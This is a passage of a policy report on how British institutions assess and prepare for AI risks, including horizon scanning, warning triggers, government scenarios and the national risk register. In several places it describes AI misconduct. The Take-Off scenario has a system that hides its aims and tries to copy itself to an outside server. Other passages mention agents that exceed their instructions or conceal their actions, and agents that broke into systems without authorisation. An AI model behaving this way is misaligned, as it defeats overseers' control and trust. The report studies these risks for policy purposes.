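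Prunkl and Whittlestone also show how the two labels make people talk past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Nick Bostrom's warnings with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom had never assumed it was coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone say the real disagreement was about how important the problem is and whether anyone can usefully work on it yet.

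They accept, however, that focusing on the most extreme problems leads researchers to different work than focusing on the best-understood ones. A minister with one spare official still has to decide which kind of problem that official will work on, so the choice is partly real.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, propose a way for people to cooperate without settling such disputes. They borrow Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which people who disagree about their reasons may still agree on a measure. This makes sense when the practical problem is urgent and the argument about reasons will not end soon. The usual example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, because governments with opposed ideologies accepted the same list of rights. Rules against AI-generated disinformation might likewise win support both from people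 worried about the next election and from people worried about whether society could still think clearly in a crisis decades from now.

The two authors add that such rules should last. A rule both sides can accept does not assume that AI will advance, and it should remain useful if AI does.

Their historical evidence is weaker. They contrast nanotechnology, where a public quarrel between two leading scientists in 2003 turned the field into a caricature, with two successes. Biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 and set shared standards for research on recombinant DNA, and a group of scientists who opposed missile defences helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. But the biologists were cautious for the same reason, fear of new infectious organisms, and the opponents of missile defence shared a theory of how it would upset nuclear deterrence. These cases suggest that experts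 have more influence when they agree, but they do not show that an agreement will hold among people who want it for different reasons.

Stix and Maas warn that an agreement of this kind may collapse when circumstances change, because nobody worked out its limits. It may also cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. They think the worst outcome is an agreement on something vague, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which hides the disagreement and changes nothing. They would rather see people agree on a certification scheme with named tests. The five principles in the UK's 2023 white paper are closer to the vague kind, since hardly anyone opposes fairness or safety and each regulator still has to decide what the principles require.

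### Where the two causes help each other and where they compete

Incident reporting is the measure that most clearly serves both sides. Someone who fears loss of control wants to hear about AI agents that acted outside their instructions, and a union wants to hear about workers whom an algorithm dismissed by mistake. Both need a place to send reports and staff who read them, but they will disagree about what counts as an incident. Biased benefit scores will never appear in the reports if the law covers only deaths and large losses. If it covers every faulty decision, staff may overlook a serious near miss among thousands of complaints.

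Independent testing also helps with both kinds of risk, up to a point. AISI tests models for dangerous abilities, and ministers can now authorise bodies such as the IWF to test them for abuse images. Both kinds of tester need access to the model, legal protection and a developer who must consider the results. But the tests themselves have little in common, and money spent on a biologist to check a model's knowledge of pathogens cannot also pay a statistician to check a benefit score. The government's past allocations were lopsided, with far more going to AISI than to regulators' AI skills.

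Expertise is the easiest thing to share. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which lacked AI specialists, would gain more from borrowing three good engineers for a few months than from another set of principles. The engineers would return knowing how AI fails in a public office.

Parliamentary time is harder to share, because each session has room for only so many bills. Ministers added the offences on abuse images and nudification tools to a broad bill on crime and policing. Duties on frontier AI developers fit less naturally into a bill on another subject. A single AI act could cover both subjects, but opponents of one half could then delay the other.

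Limits on open-weight models produce the sharpest conflict, and the opposing sides do not match the two causes exactly. Offenders make abuse images by retraining models on their own computers, so a child protection charity may have as much reason to want limits as someone who fears a pandemic. But small firms, defenders of computer networks and researchers who look for bias benefit from models they can inspect. The House of Lords committee thought the rapid spread of highly capable open models was a credible security risk, but judged that banning them outright would be disproportionate and probably ineffective.

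In 2021, Stix and Maas listed norms for releasing AI research among the most promising subjects for agreement, because people who feared crime and people who feared advanced AI both had reasons for caution. They did not consider people who fear concentrated power more than misuse, a position Narayanan and Kapoor have since defended in their argument against nonproliferation.

### Horizon scanning, step by step

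Almost everyone in this debate supports horizon scanning. A full cycle has six steps, though in everyday use the phrase can mean little more than reading the news. Two very different dangers show what each step involves: AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse, which are a present harm, and the gradual loss of human control over AI.

Analysts start by collecting signals, which are small pieces of evidence that something may be changing. For abuse images, an early signal was the guide for offenders that the IWF found in March 2023, soon followed by the charity's own counts. Loss of control has no victims to count, so analysts rely on test results, reports of agents that exceeded their instructions, and what developers disclose about how much of their research AI now does. These signals come largely from companies that decide for themselves what to publish, whereas the signals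 about abuse images come from people who look for crimes.

Analysts then discard duplicates and hype, and rank what remains by the strength of the evidence, the size of the possible harm and the speed at which it could grow. The number of cases alone would have misled them about AI-generated abuse videos, because the IWF found hardly any in 2024 and thousands the year after. In 2024 it would have been more useful to ask how much skill and money it would take to make the next thousand. For loss of control, analysts have to separate ordinary malfunctions from early steps towards the danger. An agent that hides what it has done deserves a much closer look than one that merely deletes the wrong emails. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, addresses the similar problem of distinguishing routine AI development from systems that truly improve themselves.

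Scenarios then turn the sorted signals into accounts of what might happen. An analyst of abuse images might compare a future in which offenders still need technical skill with one in which any phone can produce a convincing video. Scenarios for loss of control include the familiar one, in which a deceptive system resists its makers, and a less dramatic one, in which officials approve recommendations they no longer understand until their approval stops being a real check.

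The fourth step is to choose indicators that somebody can measure regularly and that would change early if a scenario were coming true. For abuse images, these could be the numbers of videos found, specially tuned models in circulation and children who report fakes of themselves. Loss of control needs less direct indicators, such as the length of task an AI system can finish alone or the share of AI research that AI carries out. A simpler one is how often staff overrule a system's advice. Any benefits office or hospital could count that, and a long decline would be worth explaining even if the advice had become very good.

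Each indicator also needs an owner, a named person or body who must review it and report what it means. The Home Office is the natural owner for abuse images, with Ofcom responsible for what platforms do. Responsibility for loss of control is divided among more bodies. AISI measures what models can do, DSIT keeps the AI risk register, and Burnham's Cabinet committee has existed since November 2026. No AI statute gives any of them power over a developer.

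The last element is the trigger, a decision made in advance about what will happen when an indicator reaches a certain level. Suppose that in 2023 the Home Office had promised to publish either a bill or its reasons for not having one within 60 days of analysts finding 100 AI-generated abuse videos in any six months. The figures for 2025 would have exceeded that threshold many times over. The Home Office would then have had to explain the wait, though nobody can show that the trigger would have produced the 2026 offence of possessing a specially tuned model any sooner.

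A trigger for loss of control cannot work the same way. A hundred abuse videos do terrible harm, but Parliament can still act after seeing them. If people have lost control of an important system, it may be too late to pass laws, so the trigger has to depend on an earlier event that does no damage itself.

### The white paper's central functions

In its 2023 white paper, the UK government proposed a set of central functions to support regulators, including cross-sector risk assessment and horizon scanning. The risk assessment team would keep a register of AI risks across the economy and identify those that no regulator covered. The horizon scanning team would follow trends in AI, bring together industry and researchers, and pass new risks to the assessors. The plan also covered high-impact, low-probability risks, including existential risk from artificial general intelligence and AI's effect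 on biosecurity.

Ministers were not yet willing to regulate general-purpose models, so a danger could be serious enough for officials to assess but too hypothetical to regulate. This was reasonable for a new field, but the white paper did not specify what findings from these assessments would justify regulation.

CLTR endorsed the central monitoring function and urged the government to run it according to best practice in risk management. By February 2024 DSIT had set up a central team and promised to consult on the risk register that year. Outsiders found it hard to judge the results. When the House of Lords committee asked whether the government was expanding its defences against the misuse of language models, ministers declined to give details, though they confirmed that the central AI risk function was researching cyber threats. The peers wanted the government to publish both the register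 and a classification of AI risks, aligned with the confidential national security assessment. They wrote that without a shared framework it was difficult to tell how large the problems were or which to address first.

### The AI 2030 scenarios

The government's most developed foresight work on AI comes from the Government Office for Science, which serves the chief scientific adviser. The office wrote a first set of five scenarios in 2023 and published them in April 2025. They were meant to help policymakers explore what different AI futures would involve, according to the office's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*.

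More than 70 experts helped build the scenarios. The team chose five questions that were important and highly uncertain, such as how capable AI would become and how safe it would be, and gave each question two extreme answers. This produced 32 combinations. The team removed those that contradicted themselves, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five that seemed most varied and informative.

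The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June with help from AISI and DSIT, keeps the method and updates the evidence. Job losses are now a separate, sixth question. Each scenario is scored from 1 to 5 on every question. A high score for security means AI stays under control and attackers do limited damage, and a high score for access means many companies and countries have the best models.

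| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation | The world in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Progress slows, and job losses stay mostly in junior and routine work |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Progress slows, but open models nearly match closed ones and attackers outpace defenders |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | AI can do most remote work, people stay involved, and allies share safety standards |
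| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | AI replaces many office workers, and the profits mostly go abroad |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | AI outperforms experts at nearly everything, and the leading system hides its aims |

The bottom of each scale is a plausible low for 2030. A score of 1 for capability still means AI far more capable than the systems of early 2026.

Take-Off describes a dramatic loss of control. During training, the leading system acquires goals that nobody intended, and it conceals them while an arms race between the United States and China puts it in charge of critical systems. Staff find a leaked memo suggesting that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but the incidents look isolated and the fixes seem to work. Transformation Economy describes a milder loss of control. Its AI systems are generally safe and score 4 for security, yet people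 overrule them "less and less" and gradually lose influence over decisions, which an official watching only for disobedient machines would miss.

The scenarios are not forecasts, and the Government Office for Science gives them no probabilities, so a minister cannot use them to find the likelihood that a break-even calculation needs. They assume that the British government does nothing, so that departments can add their own policies and see what difference they make. They are more useful for showing where a plan would fail. In one exercise, officials imagine that a policy they rely on does not work. For example, the government expects safety checks agreed with the leading laboratories to succeed, but they could fail if nobody can test a general-purpose system across everything it might do.

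There is little evidence that any of this changed a decision. The office says departments use the scenarios widely and keep asking for them. Its one detailed case study is of the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted three scenarios to health and care, extended them further into the future and interviewed clinicians, regulators and academics about the results. The aim was to test existing strategies and find actions that would work in several futures. The case study explains the method carefully but includes no example of a strategy that the department changed.

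The department also left out Slow Burn and Open Frontier because it assumed AI would be highly capable. That assumption may prove correct, but it weakens the exercise, because a hospital plan that works only if AI keeps improving would pass under all three remaining scenarios.

Scenarios can also age quickly. In the slowest of the June futures, AI systems of 2030 can do software work that would take an experienced person days. METR, which measures what AI models can do, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the best public models could already complete tasks of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, about half the time. Succeeding half the time is far from succeeding reliably, but on this measure the low end of the official range for 2030 had begun to look out of date within five months.

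### Why catastrophic risks lack warning indicators

The Government Office for Science tells departments to ask how they would know which future was approaching and what they would have to measure. When the House of Lords committee investigated, nobody had agreed on an answer for the gravest risks. Dame Angela McLean, the chief scientific adviser, told the peers that officials understood the warning signs of a pandemic well but "do not have that spelled out for the more catastrophic versions" of AI risk. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot". McLean expected AISI to describe better what might go wrong and how to measure it. An earlier paper by the Government Office for Science, based on work with more than 50 experts in 2023, had also found no universally agreed metrics for the most dangerous characteristics of AI models.

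The gap has a technical cause. Doctors know roughly how an outbreak spreads, so they know where to look for the next one. John McDermid, an expert on safety-critical systems at York, told the committee that civil aviation engineers design software so that they can find faults quickly. When a failure disrupted British air traffic control in 2014, they found the bug within 45 minutes. He did not think anyone could yet analyse a language model this way. Stuart Russell said that nuclear operators have to show how likely a sudden catastrophic failure is, and that developers of language models could not do the same.

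In February 2024 the peers asked AISI to publish, "as an immediate priority", an assessment of engineering pathways to catastrophe, with warning indicators. The institute has since published a good deal about what models can do.

The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, explains that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models since November 2023. Before the report, it had mostly shared the results inside government and with AI companies.

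The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* contains measurements that could be used to build indicators. Early in 2024, models completed just over 10 per cent of apprentice-level cyber tasks, and by late 2025 they completed half. Performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. The UK government's announcement of the report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, mentions early signs of capabilities linked to autonomy, though only in controlled experiments, and no harmful or spontaneous behaviour in the institute's tests. For such measurements to serve as warnings, someone must first decide what level should worry people.

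The alarm level depends on how long a response takes. Suppose an ability becomes dangerous at a certain score, the score doubles every eight months, and Britain needs two years to put defences in place. The score would double three times in those two years, so the alarm would have to sound at an eighth of the dangerous level. METR estimated in November that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the score would double between six and seven times in two years, so the alarm would have to sound at about a hundredth of the dangerous level. An ability that weak will look harmless to most people, and ministers will find it hard to justify acting on it. Shortening the response to six months would raise the alarm level to nearly a third of the dangerous level.

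In *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly of the American Institute for Security and Technology attempt to fill the gap with indicators and a severity scale. They expect loss of control to emerge gradually, which would leave time to notice it. At level 5 of their scale, the means of control have fundamentally failed and corrective measures no longer work, so triggers for government action are useful only at lower levels.

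AISI has warned ministers despite the missing indicators. Its directors, De Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister at the end of November (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. He responded within a day. This shows that expert judgment can reach the prime minister without a formal trigger, but it depended on his willingness to listen.

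### When watching replaces acting

Monitoring is politically easy because it costs little, offends no company and lets ministers say truthfully that they take a danger seriously. People who disagree about other AI policies can support it, so a compromise may stop at monitoring. If nobody has said beforehand what would justify action, each new warning sign can lead to another review. Officials also get used to bad news, so an AI ability that would have caused alarm in 2023 may seem ordinary by 2026 because it arrived in small steps.

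Even a precise indicator with a clear owner can fail. When police chiefs undid their correction for bias in face-matching software, they had good measurements and the authority to act on them, but no rule required them to keep the correction.

Defenders of scanning reply that foresight often works by changing what officials think to ask, and that when a department quietly drops a bad plan after a workshop, it leaves no public trace. The lack of documented decisions is therefore weak evidence that the scenarios had no effect. They add that scanning helps government respond faster in a crisis, because somebody already knows the subject. These are fair points, though a government that wanted to show the benefit could ask departments to record which plans they changed and why.

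They can also object that automatic triggers are themselves dangerous, and false alarms support this objection. For example, a dangerous jump in AI's abilities might have a 2 per cent chance of happening in any year, and an indicator might catch 90 per cent of such jumps but also go off in 10 per cent of ordinary years. Over a thousand years there would be about 18 true alarms and 98 false ones, so only about 16 per cent of alarms would be true. If every alarm stopped the training of large models, the country would usually suffer a large loss for no benefit. Companies would also have a reason to keep their scores just below the level that triggers an alarm.

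The same figures support a lighter trigger. A one-in-six chance of a real emergency is a good reason to spend a month on further tests, but not to close an industry. A first alarm could require AISI to investigate. A second, from an independent source, could leave the response to ministers but require them to tell Parliament within a fixed time what they will do, or why they will do nothing.

For loss of control, even this modest arrangement depends on information that companies hold, such as how much of their research is now done by AI. A developer could keep the indicator from triggering an alarm by withholding that information when it mattered most, so missing data would also have to trigger the first alarm.

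## Whether British institutions dismiss long-term risks as hypothetical

People who want more preparation often say that British institutions are biased against long-term risks, treating any distant danger as hypothetical and then ignoring it. Their favourite example is the 2022 policy paper. The claim can be tested, but an institution that studies a danger and ranks it below others has not dismissed it, even if the ranking is wrong. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, for example, took evidence on existential risk before calling concerns about it "exaggerated", and anyone who disagrees can dispute its reasons.

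British institutions would be systematically dismissing long-term risks if they never gave such risks fair consideration. A written rule could forbid officials to count harms that nobody has yet suffered. Even without such a rule, the assessment method could fail to capture those harms, whatever officials believed. Officials could also assess a risk properly and then, out of habit, do nothing about it.

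The policy paper comes closest to a rule for dismissing long-term risks as hypothetical, but it was an instruction to regulators about AI controls, had no legal force, and also listed future risks for which Britain should prepare. No similar instruction governs how the state assesses disasters in general, so most of the case that British institutions systematically dismiss long-term risks has to rest on their methods and habits.

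### How a danger gets onto the national register

The National Risk Register is based on a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. Roger Hargreaves directed the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that used to produce both. He called the assessment "the starting point for all our preparedness activity", according to the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee's *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). A danger missing from the assessment can still get funding and plans, but only by another route.

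According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), officials ask departments, the devolved governments, scientists and outside experts what could go wrong. Each risk then gets an owner, usually a department, which works out a reasonable worst-case scenario with specialists and estimates the chance that it will happen at least once in the assessment period. For floods and accidents, the owner relies on data and models. For attacks, analysts combine judgments about the attackers' intent, their capability and the target's vulnerability. The owner also scores the harm. Panels of experts from inside and outside government then challenge the figures, and officials add a confidence rating and plot the risk on a grid of likelihood against impact.

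Rare catastrophes could drop out at two points, the first being when scenarios are chosen for the risk register. A scenario had to meet a threshold of likelihood to be included, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, which Baroness Hallett published in July 2024. The threshold cannot be very high, since the lowest likelihood score covers chances below 0.2 per cent, and a national power cut has stayed on the register although officials think it highly unlikely.

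The definition of the scenario is a more serious obstacle. Assessors discard highly unlikely variations before they score anything. This does little harm with river floods, where the worst plausible case is bad enough to plan for. With AI, people disagree mainly about the extreme variations, and a cautious official could discard them without recording why.

Lack of precedent is a weak excuse for not scoring a risk. The official estimate for pandemic influenza, a 3 per cent chance in any year, came from counting three pandemics in the twentieth century. There are no cases of AI escaping human control on a national scale to count. But the 2026 register also scores a "nuclear miscalculation" between other countries, which has no useful count either, so assessors can rely on judgment when they think a danger deserves a score.

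The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee found that estimates of likelihood could be uncertain by a factor of ten or more. Each column of the grid covers only a fivefold range, so a poorly understood risk could belong in any of two or three columns. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser and later Labour's science minister, warned against using a risk's position on the grid to decide how much attention it should get.

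### Two years, five years and twenty

The assessment period has changed more than once. Until 2019 the Civil Contingencies Secretariat produced two documents, one covering domestic emergencies over five years and the other wider threats to national security over twenty. It then merged them, and by 2021 the committee found that officials were assessing every risk over two years. Hargreaves defended the short period, saying it allowed a more detailed and less uncertain account of each risk. Vallance told the peers that with a two-year outlook "you get the wrong answer".

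Officials partly gave way in the assessment they completed in 2022, which introduced the present time horizons of two years for malicious acts and five for other risks. In its guide to the 2026 register, the UK Government justifies the difference by saying that malicious threats change faster. Officials have not restored the twenty-year view to the scored assessment.

Critics are slightly wrong about where a short assessment period does harm. It lowers the probability of all risks with a constant annual chance, so it changes their scores much more than their ranking. It does most harm to the assessment of growing dangers, such as the invented second example in the table, whose annual chance is 0.01 per cent for five years and 3 per cent after that.

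| Danger | Over 2 years | Over 5 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza, steady at 3% a year | 6% (score 4) | 14% (score 4) | 46% (score 5) |
| Danger that grows after five years | 0.02% (score 1) | 0.05% (score 1) | 37% (score 5) |

The growing danger moves from the lowest score to the highest if assessors look twenty years ahead instead of five. Many people who worry about advanced AI expect a similar pattern, with little chance of disaster from present systems and a much greater chance from later ones. An official who applied the five-year period scrupulously would give their worry the lowest score, even with no prejudice against it. This is the best evidence that the assessment method itself excludes long-term risks.

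Officials also score attacks over two years and accidents over five, so an attack can score lower than an accident with the same annual chance. An accident with a 2 per cent chance each year has a chance of nearly 10 per cent over five years and scores 4, while an attack with the same annual chance has a chance of just under 4 per cent over two years and scores 3. Officials then place both on one grid so that readers can compare them. An attack with a pathogen made using AI would be scored over two years, so it could score lower than an accident that was equally likely each year.

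A group at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, suggested to the peers that assessors should also consider a risk's "velocity", meaning how fast it can go from unlikely to likely. In a related change, the government has since 2025 updated entries whenever better evidence arrives instead of waiting for the next edition, according to the BCI's *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025). Frequent updates help, but under a five-year window a growing danger still scores low until it is at most five years away, which is too late if the defences take longer than that to build.

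### What Covid-19 showed about the method

The House of Lords committee on extreme risks, appointed in October 2020 during the pandemic, heard 85 witnesses and was allowed to read a restricted version of the security assessment. It concluded that the assessment process failed to account for "chronic or long-term risks" and was biased against unlikely, high-impact events. It also described a "traditional disincentive" to spend money on disasters that may not happen, even though prevention is much cheaper than response. Ministers agreed "with the spirit" of this in the UK Government's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), dated 17 March, four months before the AI policy paper.

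The committee cited the 2017 register, in which officials expected an emerging infectious disease to kill up to 100 people. By mid-November 2021, 166,730 people in the UK had died with Covid-19 recorded on their death certificates.

The comparison is unfair on its own, because in the same register officials gave a range of 20,000 to 750,000 deaths for pandemic influenza, which they had ranked in the top tier of risks since 2010. They did not dismiss a deadly pandemic as too hypothetical to plan for, but they expected influenza to cause it. Just before Covid-19, the classified assessment had a worst case of 820,000 deaths from influenza and 200 from any other new disease.

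According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the smaller number was based on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003, caused by a coronavirus that did not spread easily enough to become a pandemic. The government's scientific advisers had said that an outbreak on that scale was likely, but that they could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything larger. The Department of Health and Social Care then used SARS as the only basis for its scenario. In effect, officials took the lack of an estimate for a larger outbreak to mean that any outbreak would be small, and anyone who assesses a poorly understood AI risk could make the same mistake. Hallett rejected the defence that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event nobody could have foreseen, because SARS and a related disease, MERS, had already shown what coronaviruses could do.

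Disbelief was only part of the reason. Piers Millett, a biosecurity specialist, told the peers that senior policymakers had reacted with "incredulity" to the idea of a disease that killed millions. But Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat before Hargreaves, told the Inquiry that her staff lacked the capacity to work through several pandemic scenarios.

What happened after the assessments is further evidence of habit. In 2016 the government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and learned that its plans could not cope with a severe one. Karen Reddin, a disaster management lecturer who took part, attributed the failure to act on the lessons to the competing demands of the EU referendum and Brexit, and to a "lack of will". The 2018 Biological Security Strategy devoted one of its 48 pages to implementation. Several official risk assessments referred to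 a national contingency plan for SARS, but the Inquiry asked for the plan, never received it and doubted that it had existed. Planners had also assumed that a pandemic would run its course, so they considered how to cope with mass illness but hardly considered how to prevent it.

Both inquiries took place after a disaster, when the missing scenario was obvious. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former minister responsible for resilience, said that no amount of horizon scanning would prevent every surprise. That is a reasonable defence of the failure to list a coronavirus pandemic, but it does not excuse the neglect of influenza, which officials had ranked first for years. Since even the top place on the national register did not produce adequate preparation, adding loss of control over AI, as some people want, would not guarantee it either.

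Officials have since corrected the narrowest part of the assessment. The 2026 register includes "disease X", a pandemic from a pathogen nobody has identified, and rates its impact as catastrophic and its likelihood as 5 to 25 per cent over five years. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module* also describes a broader recommendation, that officials stop relying on single worst-case scenarios and assess long-term risks along with short-term ones. Officials have added eight linked scenarios to the register's 87 separate risks, but the reasonable worst case is still the basic unit of assessment.

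### Where the government records AI

The 2020 register had a section on long-term (chronic) risks, but officials temporarily left these out of the 2022 security assessment, and therefore out of the public register of August 2023, while they devised a separate process for them. The 2023 edition kept a few short descriptions as examples. The one on AI, written three months before the Bletchley summit, mentioned misinformation and the danger that Britain would become less competitive if it handled the technology badly.

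The replacement, the *Chronic risks analysis* of July 2025, is much better suited to dangers that develop slowly. In it, the UK Government invites organisations to imagine how several risks might combine over one year, five years and "20 years and beyond", so that they don't miss a growing danger by looking only at the short term.

Even so, the chapter on AI leaves out loss of control. The chapter is about frontier AI and covers biased outputs, poisoned training data, privacy, fraud, abuse images, cyber attacks, disinformation, job losses and energy use. A diagram lists the possibility that frontier AI might help someone design biological weapons. The definition at the start includes a warning that progress may outpace safety measures. But the two longer-term uncertainties the chapter discusses are employment and an arms race between countries. The document is devoted to long-term risks,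 yet the government covered present harms from AI more fully than loss of control, the long-term danger that worries many researchers most. The government plans another edition before the end of this Parliament, which could last until 2029.

In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss of control. Jarvis replied that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the *Chronic risks analysis* incorporated it. That was true of AI, but not of loss of control. He also mentioned scenarios in DSIT's own register, which are evidence against the charge of dismissal because officials have at least recorded the danger. But he did not describe the scenarios, say how likely they were or give a plan for responding to them.

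The new entries that the government highlighted in its July 2026 guide cover cyber attacks on water companies and data centres, a large digital failure, interference in elections, and disruption to the courts and the gas network. None is a scenario in which people lose control of AI, which appears mainly as something that makes cyber attacks faster and easier. The government withholds some highly sensitive risks from the public register, so the classified version may contain more.

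Loss of control could be a sudden emergency or a slow erosion, so making officials choose between the two suits it badly. In 2012 the Government Office for Science published an alternative, a classification by the German risk researcher Ortwin Renn that uses nine indicators, including reversibility, persistence and the delay between cause and damage. One of its classes, "Pandora's box", covers risks whose likelihood and impact are both uncertain and whose damage would be widespread, lasting and irreversible. Loss of control fits that description, and officials could classify it this way without estimating its likelihood as a percentage. In evidence to the Lords committee, Renn said that Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland use versions of his system.

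### What ministers promised and what they paid for

The UK government said in its National AI Strategy of 22 September 2021 that it takes "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, along with the unforeseeable changes such a system would bring. Non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence means an AI system with abilities as broad as a person's that pursues aims its makers did not intend. The strategy also made the Office for AI, a government unit, responsible for coordinating work across departments to assess long-term AI risks accurately.

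Maas, Cooke and colleagues at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk quoted both passages with approval a few days later in *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (2021). As another sign of interest, they noted that Boris Johnson had quoted Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about human extinction, in a speech to the United Nations on the day the strategy came out. They also praised ministers for treating existential risk as a separate category in a consultation on national resilience, though they thought the government still needed to do more to identify such risks.

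The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport produced both the 2021 strategy and the 2022 policy paper. The two are compatible because the department promised assessment in the strategy and addressed controls in the policy paper. The same division of labour has continued since.

Few governments have spent as much as the UK on a danger that has not yet caused a disaster. Funding began in 2023 with £100 million for the AI taskforce. When the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, ministers promised to maintain its 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, as long as the need continued, which is where the figure of about £400 million comes from. The institute's founding document made loss of control one of its priorities for testing. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research into keeping advanced AI systems under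 control and acting as people intend.

Ministers have also continued to refer to the long term. In a written answer in March 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, described a "long‑term, science-led approach" that allowed for very rapid progress in AI.

### How bias left the institute's remit

In November 2023 the government took a broad view of AI safety. Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the Bletchley summit, whether unacceptable bias in an AI system was a safety risk. "I think it is a safety risk," Clifford replied (*Oral evidence*, 2023). He said he personally rejected the division between short-term and long-term risks, and pointed out that the summit had held sessions on bias and discrimination as well as on terrorists with biological weapons.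 The AI Safety Institute's founding document also covered effects on society, including biased outputs.

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His department announced that the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office.

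So when ministers narrowed the remit, they removed bias, a harm with documented victims, and kept loss of control, which has none. This counts against the view that British institutions always favour visible harms over speculative ones. It doesn't prove that they favour speculative ones, because the institute also kept fraud and abuse images, which are as visible as any harm from AI. Kyle drew the line between security and fairness. Three days earlier, Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, and some critics saw the change as a gesture to Washington, where talk of AI bias had become unwelcome. Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, which, if true, would mean that bias had never been a large part of it.

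### Attention, money and law

The UK has passed laws against only some of the present harms from AI. The record therefore only partly supports a neater version of the complaint, that the UK legislated on present harms but responded to long-term risks with research and speeches.

| Type of risk | Attention | Money | Law since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme risks from frontier AI | Bletchley, AISI's reports, Burnham's Cabinet committee | £100 million in 2023, about £400 million planned by 2030 | No act on frontier AI |
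| Abuse images and sexual deepfakes | High, especially after the Grok case | 450 Ofcom staff on all of online safety, besides police work | New offences and duties in 2023, 2025 and 2026 |
| Biased and automated decisions | High among campaigners, lower among ministers | £10 million for regulators' AI skills of every kind | Parliament loosened the rules in 2025 |

The forty-to-one ratio between AISI's funding and funding for regulators' skills exaggerates the imbalance between spending on long-term and present risks. Much of AISI's budget pays for work on cyber attacks and crime, which are not distant risks, while police forces, courts and regulators deal with present harms from general budgets that are not labelled "AI". The ratio is still too large for labelling alone to explain.

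British institutions neglect biased decisions most. AISI's remit stopped covering them in the same year that Parliament relaxed the rules meant to protect people from them. The department that measured a disparity in its own fraud model kept using the model. If dismissal means that officials have evidence of a danger and choose not to act on it, this is a clearer case than anything in the treatment of long-term risk.

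The UK lacks legislation on extreme AI risks, although Parliament has legislated for the distant future before. The Climate Change Act 2008 set a legally binding target for 2050, created an independent committee to check progress and required the government to plan for the effects of a warmer climate. Ministers have been accountable for meeting that timetable ever since. By 2008, scientists had been measuring the warming for decades and could say roughly how much each further tonne of carbon dioxide would add. Nobody can yet estimate how much a change in AI development would alter the chance of losing control of it. The climate example suggests that this uncertainty, together with the fear of driving companies away, has done more to hold back AI legislation than the long timescale has.

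## How far the hypothetical risks have become real

In 2023 and early 2024, British officials and peers made predictions about AI for specific dates, several of which have passed or soon will. Hardly any of the graver harms had happened when they wrote, so the predictions show which harms careful people still considered hypothetical. By December 2026, AI agents had broken into computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. No deepfake had decided an election by the predicted date, and no catastrophe had occurred.

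### What officials and peers predicted

The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, published in October 2023 just before the Bletchley summit, sets out what government analysts expected over the next 18 months. It includes a probability yardstick, which gives a percentage range for words such as "unlikely". The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee used much the same vocabulary in February 2024. The table applies the government's percentages to both.

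| Prediction | On the yardstick | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government: generative AI is "unlikely" to fully automate computer hacking by 2025 | 25–35% chance that it would | Held, but narrowly |
| Government: the need for physical supplies will "almost certainly" hinder sophisticated physical attacks | 95–100% | Held |
| Government: open models are "highly unlikely" to overtake the best commercial ones by 2025 | 10–20% chance that they would | Held |
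| Government: political risks will become as significant as digital ones by 2025 | None given | Not borne out in elections |
| Government: threats that nobody has anticipated will "almost certainly" emerge | 95–100% | Held |
| Lords: a catastrophe is "not likely within three years" | No exact equivalent | Holding, with two months left |
| Lords: it is "almost certain" that no existential risk will materialise within three years | At most a 5% chance that one would | Holding, with two months left |
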